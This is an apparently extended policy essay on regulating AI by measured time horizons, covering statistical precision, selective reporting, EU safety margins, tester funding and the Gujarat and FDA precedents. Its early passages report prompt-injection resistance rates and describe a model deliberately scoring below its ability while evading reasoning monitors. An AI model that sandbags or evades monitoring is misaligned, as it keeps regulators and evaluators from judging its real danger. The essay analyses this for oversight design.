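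Resistance to another kind of attack, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, according to the card. The precision of the second figure depends on the number of attempts. Two failures in 1,000 independent attempts would give a confidence interval from about 99.3% to 99.98%. With 100,000 attempts and a score of 99.79%, the interval would run from 99.76% to 99.82%.

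Repeats serve a different purpose in the card's tests of persistent attackers, where the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt in a series. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would resist all 100 in a series only 37% of the time. This is a sensible measure of danger because a real attacker can try again. It would be a poor way to estimate a time horizon, which METR defines by the average chance of success. A law based on time horizons would have to specify whether it meant average success or success on every attempt.

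The card also includes an example of an error that confidence intervals don't cover. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the test wrongly. A public change log shows the correction and the reason for it. A horizon law could require such a log, because a developer that quietly corrected only the mistakes that hurt it would bias the result without altering any single test.

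The section list of OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to decide each threshold from "additional informational assessments". If a company makes this division in advance, it is harder to reclassify an inconvenient test as informational after seeing the result. METR's November report mentions STREAM, a standard for what companies should report to show that their tests are rigorous. A common format would let outsiders compare system cards without relying on each company's choice of what to include.

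OpenAI's findings on deliberate underperformance are more troubling for a horizon law. When its researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could score below its real ability without being detected. One of METR's checks on GPT-5 was to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. That check is weaker for Astra, and OpenAI reported in its November card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring even better in some tests. A developer seeking clearance would have a reason to want a low score, which OpenAI did not have.

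### Choosing among private results

The clearest evidence that AI developers select favourable results comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, where developers compete for high scores. Visitors to the website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a score, similar to a chess rating. Developers advertise this score, usually without the confidence interval that the site prints beside it.

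*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find privately tested models, the researchers collected comparisons from the site and used questions whose answers revealed who had made the anonymous models. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the months before it released Llama 4. Developers with access to private testing could see how each version did and publish only the result they liked.

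The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. This 17-point gap is small, since it means the higher-scoring model should win about 52% of comparisons between the two, but several other models scored in between. If chance alone gave each submission a standard error of 8 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average.

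Meta's 27 versions were presumably not identical, so some of the gain from choosing the best would have been real. Testing several versions and releasing the best one is ordinary product development. But if a company publishes the winner's score from the same votes it used to choose the winner, that score tends to be inflated by luck. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove most of this bias. A horizon law could require one, with new tasks, whenever a developer had tried more than one version.

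LMArena rejected much of the criticism. It said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that the contest was not unfair just because one developer submitted more models than another. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. It was more open to the paper's complaint that some developers' models appeared in far more comparisons than others. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%.

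Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so its researchers had an interest in the outcome. But the dispute is only about the effect and fairness of private testing, not whether it happens. Meta also advertised the second-place score of an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

In 2025 LMArena's ranking also accounted for uncertainty in a way that could reward it, as the lower-bound rule does. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. A model with few votes had a wide interval, so fewer models could be clearly better, and it tended to rank higher. There is no evidence that developers kept their vote counts low to exploit this, and they had little control over them.

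This evidence comes from developers that wanted to look capable. It supports the prediction that developers will test privately and report selectively when the rules allow it. A law that rewarded low scores would encourage them to use the same methods to get low scores, but it is less certain that they would go that far. A developer caught hiding a poor chat score suffers little harm, while one caught hiding a dangerous ability from a regulator could face fines and a ruined reputation.

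### Safety margins in the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and this brings extra duties. A developer can calculate that number from its training records, so it doesn't need a confidence interval. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but if the evidence is too weak, the model stays in the stricter class, as it would under the upper-bound rule.

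The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter calls for each developer to define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and to decide in advance which levels are acceptable. The developer must then include a safety margin when comparing a model with those levels.

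The margin has to allow for several kinds of uncertainty. A model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because someone gives it better tools. The tests may not have brought out its full ability, and safeguards may fail or be circumvented. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which would account for errors that a confidence interval leaves out. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by a factor of 1.55 when METR enlarged its task suite. A developer using this one revision as a guide would need an estimate below about 5.2 hours to claim that a system was under an 8-hour level.

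The code doesn't specify a confidence level or the size of the margin. Its testing requirements are also general. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, including being reproducible and producing results that hold outside the test, and developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation. Developers can express the estimated risk as a probability distribution, a score or a position in a matrix, so they can follow the code without calculating an interval.

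The effect on testing depends on how the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, treats the margin. If a developer that runs more tasks and shows good elicitation may use a smaller margin, the code rewards better evidence, as the upper-bound rule does. If every developer adopts a customary margin, such as half the limit, the margin works like the fixed 3.5-hour limit considered earlier, and no developer gains from testing beyond what the office expects. A developer that chooses its own margin after seeing its results has the least reason to make its estimates more precise, because it can choose a margin that its model satisfies.

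## Who runs the tests and who pays for precision

An upper-bound rule gives developers a reason to want precise tests, but it doesn't settle who should run them or pay for them. Testing requires writing long tasks and timing people doing them, then running each new system on those tasks. The tasks can be reused, but each new system adds the cost of another run, so a law could assign the two costs to different payers.

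### The cost of tasks and the cost of runs

METR pays at least $50 an hour to the programmers it times, according to Lee, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. The table applies that wage to the earlier example, in which four people attempt each of 31 long tasks.

| Length of each task | One attempt | Four attempts at each of 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $400 | about $50,000 |
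| 40 hours | $2,000 | about $250,000 |
| 160 hours | $8,000 | about $1 million |

These are minimum figures because they leave out the work of designing and checking the tasks. Recruitment is another obstacle. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs.

Once the tasks exist, any number of systems can attempt them, so developers have a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Suppose a set of tasks costs $1 million and is worth $300,000 to each of ten developers. The set is worth $3 million to them together, but none of them would buy it alone.

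A fixed legal limit would keep this shared cost below METR's, because METR has to keep writing longer tasks to measure the best systems. A regulator with an 8-hour limit would mainly need tasks near 8 hours, and these would stay useful for years if nobody leaked them. Developers shouldn't write these tasks, because each would prefer ones that its own system fails.

Running a system through the tests is a private cost, since the results describe only that system. METR needs roughly 1,000 runs, six per task, and at least one or two weeks of work. For an unreleased model, it also has to set up access controls. For an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because otherwise the private tasks could leak.

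METR doesn't have the capacity to test every notable system. When it updated its results in May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a law required a test before clearance, developers would need many more testers than METR can supply.

### Four ways to pay for a test

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who decides how much to test | Main danger under an upper-bound rule |
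|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own system | No outside tester | The developer | Weak elicitation |
| The developer pays an outside tester | The developer | The developer | Testers compete by being lenient |
| Developers pay into a pool | The pool | The pool, or the developer if it can order more | A fixed test leaves no way to buy precision |
| The public pays | The regulator | The regulator | Developers with almost no chance apply anyway |

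A developer that tests its own system has the staff and tools to do it, and knows better than anyone how capable the system is. In the earlier example, where clearance was worth the cost of ten suites, the developer of a 4-hour system would buy three suites without an order from the regulator. But the rule rewards a low estimate as well as a narrow interval, and no outsider would be there to notice if the developer tested the system without one of the tools it normally uses.

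An outside tester could notice, but it also wants the developer to hire it again. Suppose the tester earns a $50,000 profit on each test, and a strict report would lose it the developer's next four tests, or $200,000 in profit. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, leniency is more profitable on average unless exposure would cost the tester more than $4 million. The tester can be lenient without falsifying anything by spending less time on elicitation, which lowers both the estimate and its own costs.

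If developers pay into a pool and the pool assigns testers, testers no longer lose business by writing strict reports. Whether developers still have a reason to want precision depends on the fee. If everyone pays a flat fee for a test of fixed size, a developer has no way to narrow its confidence interval. If the flat fee covers as many test suites as a developer asks for, developers just below the limit will ask for far too many, since a 7-hour system needs 79 suites for an 80% chance of clearance. Charging for each extra suite avoids both problems.

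The public also benefits from good evidence, which is a reason for public funding. However, public funding removes the cost that deters developers from testing systems with almost no chance of clearance. With one suite, an 11.3-hour system has a 0.3% chance of clearance, so a regulator that tested 100 such systems could expect about 0.3 mistaken clearances on average. The greater harm would be to its budget, because it would have paid for about 100,000 runs on systems that belonged in the stricter class.

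A regulator that pays for testing must also decide how many suites to fund for each system. With three suites, a 4-hour system has an 81% chance of clearance and a 7-hour system has an 8% chance. The developer probably has some idea which kind of system it has, but the regulator doesn't. This is the best argument for charging developers for precision, since a developer spending its own money will tend to buy precision where it is most likely to change the result.

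### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to choose and pay testers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant hires and pays. Auditors visit in three seasons of the year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes.

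The system had strict rules on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

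The sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research network that runs such experiments, auditors knew about these backchecks but not when they would happen.
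- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the ordinary audits, the researchers also had the colleges take unannounced readings at some of the other plants. They found that 29% of the ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal standard, with many of the false readings just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

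Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution, on average, than the others. The plants with the highest readings, which also faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

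Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, for example, a plant could bribe its well-paid auditor, and without random assignment an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency. They also have some non-randomized evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year.

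The central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test a pool financed by the plants. Such a pool would have to collect fees from companies that might dispute the amount. The regulator nevertheless adopted part of the scheme in 2015, when it issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

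Developers under a horizon law would want low readings, as the plants did, so their auditors would face the same temptation to report them. A regulator could use one of the researchers' methods and look for an unusual number of intervals whose upper ends fall just below the limit.

A backcheck would be more likely to catch poor elicitation if the second tester used the same tasks as the first. Suppose poor elicitation halves a system's measured horizon, an error of one doubling. With different tasks, the difference between the two testers' estimates would have a standard error of 0.86 doublings, so one backcheck could easily miss the problem. With the same tasks and six runs each, the standard error would be only about 0.24 doublings, and the problem would be obvious. The second tester would still have to choose its own tools and budget, because repeating the test with the same poor setup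 would give the same low result.

### Fees for drug reviews in the United States

Drug companies have paid for part of drug regulation in the United States since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company applying to sell a new drug pays FDA a fee in addition to what it spends on trials. The fee now exceeds $4 million for most applications with clinical data, and FDA aims to decide by agreed deadlines. The fee is the same whether or not FDA approves the drug, and the company can't take its application to a more lenient regulator.

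The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs saved well over 100,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety withdrawals and severe warnings afterwards than other drugs did. FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines that accompanied the money, not necessarily from the money itself. Congress renews the programme every five years, after FDA and the industry negotiate its goals, so companies can influence the pace of reviews even though they can't buy an approval.

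A horizon law could use fees to pay for testers that METR's donors don't fund. But promising quick results would be risky, because the regulator would need time to check for weak elicitation.

### Which developers can afford precision

If developers pay for every suite, clearance can depend more on the size of a company's business than on the ability of its system. Suppose clearance is worth the price of 2 suites to a small company and 200 to a large one, perhaps because the large company has 100 times the sales at stake. The small company has a 4-hour system. One suite would give it a 37% chance of clearance, which is worth less than the suite costs, so it doesn't test. The large company has a 7-hour system and buys about 80 suites, which give it about an 80% chance of clearance. The regulator will probably clear the more capable system and leave the weaker one in the stricter class.

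The values would be closer for small and large companies if the stricter class imposed the same fixed costs on everyone. Avoiding duties that cost $20 million would be worth at least as much to a small company as to a large one. The small company's difficulty would then be paying for several test suites without knowing the result.

Many open-weight developers give their models away, so they have little income to pay for tests. Other people can then add tools or train the model further, and each new version might need its own clearance. A law would have to say who pays for those tests. But outsiders can check an open-weight developer's results without its permission. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

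Under the upper-bound rule, a rich developer whose system is above the limit gains nothing by paying for more precise tests if they are honest. The danger comes when the developer also controls elicitation, so making developers pay for precision is much safer if someone else picks the tester.

### A public suite with optional extra testing

A mixed scheme could share some testing costs among developers and leave the rest to each one. A public body would build a large bank of secret tasks near the limit, funded by a levy on developers in proportion to their revenue. Every developer seeking clearance would have to take at least one suite, run by an assigned tester. It could order more suites before testing began, and would pay only for the runs.

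Suppose creating the tasks makes up four-fifths of the cost of a suite. If clearance is worth the full cost of ten suites to a developer, it would cover 50 suites when the developer pays only for the runs. The table shows how many suites developers would buy if they knew their systems' true horizons.

| True horizon | Suites bought at full cost | Chance of clearance | Suites bought at the cost of runs | Chance of clearance |
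|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 3 | 81% | 6 | 98% |
| 5 h | 4 | 60% | 10 | 94% |
| 6 h | 1 | 10% | 18 | 82% |
| 7 h | 0 | 0% | 1 | 5% |

Sharing the cost of tasks moves the point where testing collapses from between 5 and 6 hours to between 6 and 7. It also helps the small company with the 4-hour system. Clearance is worth the price of two test suites to the company at full cost. At the lower price, the same amount would cover ten suites, so the company would buy three and have an 81% chance of being cleared.

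The bank would need at least 18 suites to serve the developer of the 6-hour system. If each contained 31 eight-hour tasks, timing people on all of them would cost about $900,000 at METR's minimum wage. With 160-hour tasks, the timing would cost about $18 million, so the levy would have to grow with the limit. Buying more suites from the bank wouldn't correct any error that all its tasks shared.

Some developers would gamble again if prices were lower. If they paid only for the runs, developers whose systems have horizons of up to about 8.3 hours would profit on average from buying one suite and hoping for a lucky result. In the example, an application fee equal to a quarter of a suite's running cost would be enough to stop this. The FDA can waive its fee for a small company's first drug application, and a horizon regulator could do the same, but waiving the fee for every application from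 a small company would let these companies gamble cheaply.

Unlike the extra suites, the minimum test is meant to give the regulator some evidence about every system whose developer wants clearance, even if that developer would otherwise submit a very small test. Developers content with the stricter class would still have no reason to apply, so to learn about their systems, the regulator would have to require the test of them too and might have to pay for it.

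### Outside evaluators of AI companies in late 2026

AI companies are moving towards using outside testers that they choose themselves. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also aim for independent board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

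These auditors will monitor safety in general and won't classify systems by time horizon. But a company that hires its own auditor has the kind of influence over it that Gujarat's plants had over theirs, and auditors there filed false reports even though the state could strike them off for dishonesty.

The EU code of practice, which also calls for safety margins, asks developers to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early but couldn't find a suitable evaluator. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help. The developer still appoints the evaluator, rather than having one assigned at random as in Gujarat.

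METR relies mainly on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free model access that companies would normally charge for. In effect, donors pay for its tasks and staff, while developers bear much of the cost of running their own models. METR also receives some public money. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and its supporters include the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

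In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

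Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company's evaluators shouldn't hold shares in it or depend on it financially. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them.

A tester needs more than separate finances to be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR discloses the social ties. Random assignment of testers wouldn't remove those ties if most qualified testers came from the same small community, but a law could at least stop the developer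 from ending the test.

METR's published reviews suggest that it can still criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These are only two reviews, and nobody knows what METR would have written if Anthropic had paid it.

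### Control over what evaluators publish

Anthropic didn't pay METR for the November assessment. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

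The agreement limited the effect of Anthropic's redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, although the company decides whether information falls into a category it may redact.

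A developer that pays its tester may influence the tester's conclusion. Even if the developer can only redact the report, it can prevent outsiders from checking that conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have disagreed with the conclusion.

Gujarat's reform addressed both payment and checking, because the engineering colleges could visit the same plants and take their own readings. Public funding for METR would not have given readers the missing evidence about Anthropic. Full publication would make a biased test easier to detect, but it would not remove a tester's wish to please a client.

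A horizon law could protect confidential information by giving the regulator the full test record and publishing only a shorter version. That version could include the estimate, its interval, the number of tasks and runs, and the budget for each run, which would reveal little about how a developer built its system.

The tasks would have to remain secret, or developers could prepare their systems for them. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the test exactly, even if the developer redacted nothing. A second tester, assigned at random and given the same tasks, could repeat it for them and publish whether its result agreed with the first.
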